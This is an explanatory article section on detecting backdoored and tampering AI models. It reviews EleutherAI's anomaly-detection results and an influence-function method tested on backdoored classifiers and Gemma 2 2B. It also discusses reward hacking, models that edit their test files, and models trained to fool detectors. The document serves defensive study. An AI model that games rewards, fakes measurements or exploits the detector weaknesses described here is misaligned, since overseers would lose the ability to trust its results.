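The populations row is the most worrying. Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, yet the detectors did no better than guessing, with a best single result of 0.58. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls Llama's behaviour "still unambiguously quirky", although its two ways of answering differed less than Mistral's, which may have left less to detect. The update concludes that a model could develop an important anomaly that these methods would miss. EleutherAI then made the work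 a lower priority.

Running several detectors at once wouldn't have helped much. Across datasets and layers, the scores of different activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so the detectors were nearly redundant. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.6, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

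### Shaking the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and record how each change affects the model's loss on every example. The loss here measures how far the altered model has moved away from its original answer. If two answers depend on the same machinery, the same changes should disturb both. The score for a test example $x$ is the average correlation with the trusted examples $z$,

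$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x; w)\big),$$

where $T$ is the trusted set, $w$ runs over the altered weights and $\ell$ is the loss. A low score means that nothing in the trusted set explains the answer. The method is based on influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model.

They tested it mainly on backdoors. For image classifiers they used a rating that combines the reduction in the attack's success with any loss of ordinary accuracy:

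$$\frac{(\text{reduction in attack success}) - (\text{loss of accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that judges each image on its own averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. A batch version, which compares all the test images with one another, averaged 0.97. With only 0.1% poisoned, the best single-image version scored 0.63 and the batch version 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the best rival.

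On language models, the method came close to perfect AUROC.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Best rival | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| a special word in the prompt, early in training | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| a biography that shows the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| a special word, in a model trained to hide its activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the model in the last row to fool a detector based on activations, not the influence method, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. A fairer test would use a model trained to fool the influence method. That method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on a fast chip, while competing methods take about a tenth of a second. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and saving the influence method for suspicious cases.

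The method needs little trusted data. On one image task, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. When 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the same backdoor, the AUROC of the average-correlation version fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. This tolerance matters for detecting tampering because a grader can seldom be certain that the trusted set contains no fakes.

The method may not do as well on faked measurements. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it works because a backdoor must use weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on, or it would damage those answers and be noticed. An AI that fakes camera footage may instead use the same planning and prediction that it uses to guard the diamond, so its honest and dishonest answers could respond to the same changes. The method also tends to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones even when nobody has attacked them, so a grader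 using it might reject an honest success because the AI had found a new way to do the job. The researchers did find that the method could separate the two ways of answering in quirky models, but they tested this on arithmetic, where EleutherAI's detectors already worked.

### Tampering that nobody planted

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the tampering themselves or trained a model to show the odd behaviour. No AI in the vault experiments had a positive reading as its goal, or had to find a way to get one. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which looks for reward hacking in a model's activations, also tested its detector on behaviour that researchers had taught. They trained one copy of the model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions.

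*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes several more models built to hide something, and mentions an argument that censored language models are a more natural test because the knowledge they withhold is real. Censored models would be an improvement, but withholding a fact is different from faking the evidence for it.

In 2023 Roger and colleagues proposed a closer test, in which reinforcement learning rewards an AI for good measurements and the AI has to discover the tampering itself. The AI would then have to understand the tampering well enough to carry it out. The two models that Redwood Research trained until they learned to edit their test files would be a good starting point, although a test file is more like a single gauge than a network of independent sensors.

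The hardest version would also make the detector's verdict part of the reward, which the original experiments did not do. In a discussion of the team's follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), one commenter argues that an AI trained this way would have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and honest work. The team hopes that tampering stays so obvious to the AI that a fixed detector keeps working. They also admit that they have no precise definition of measurement tampering, so even a researcher with full access to a model can't always tell whether a dataset has the structure their methods need.
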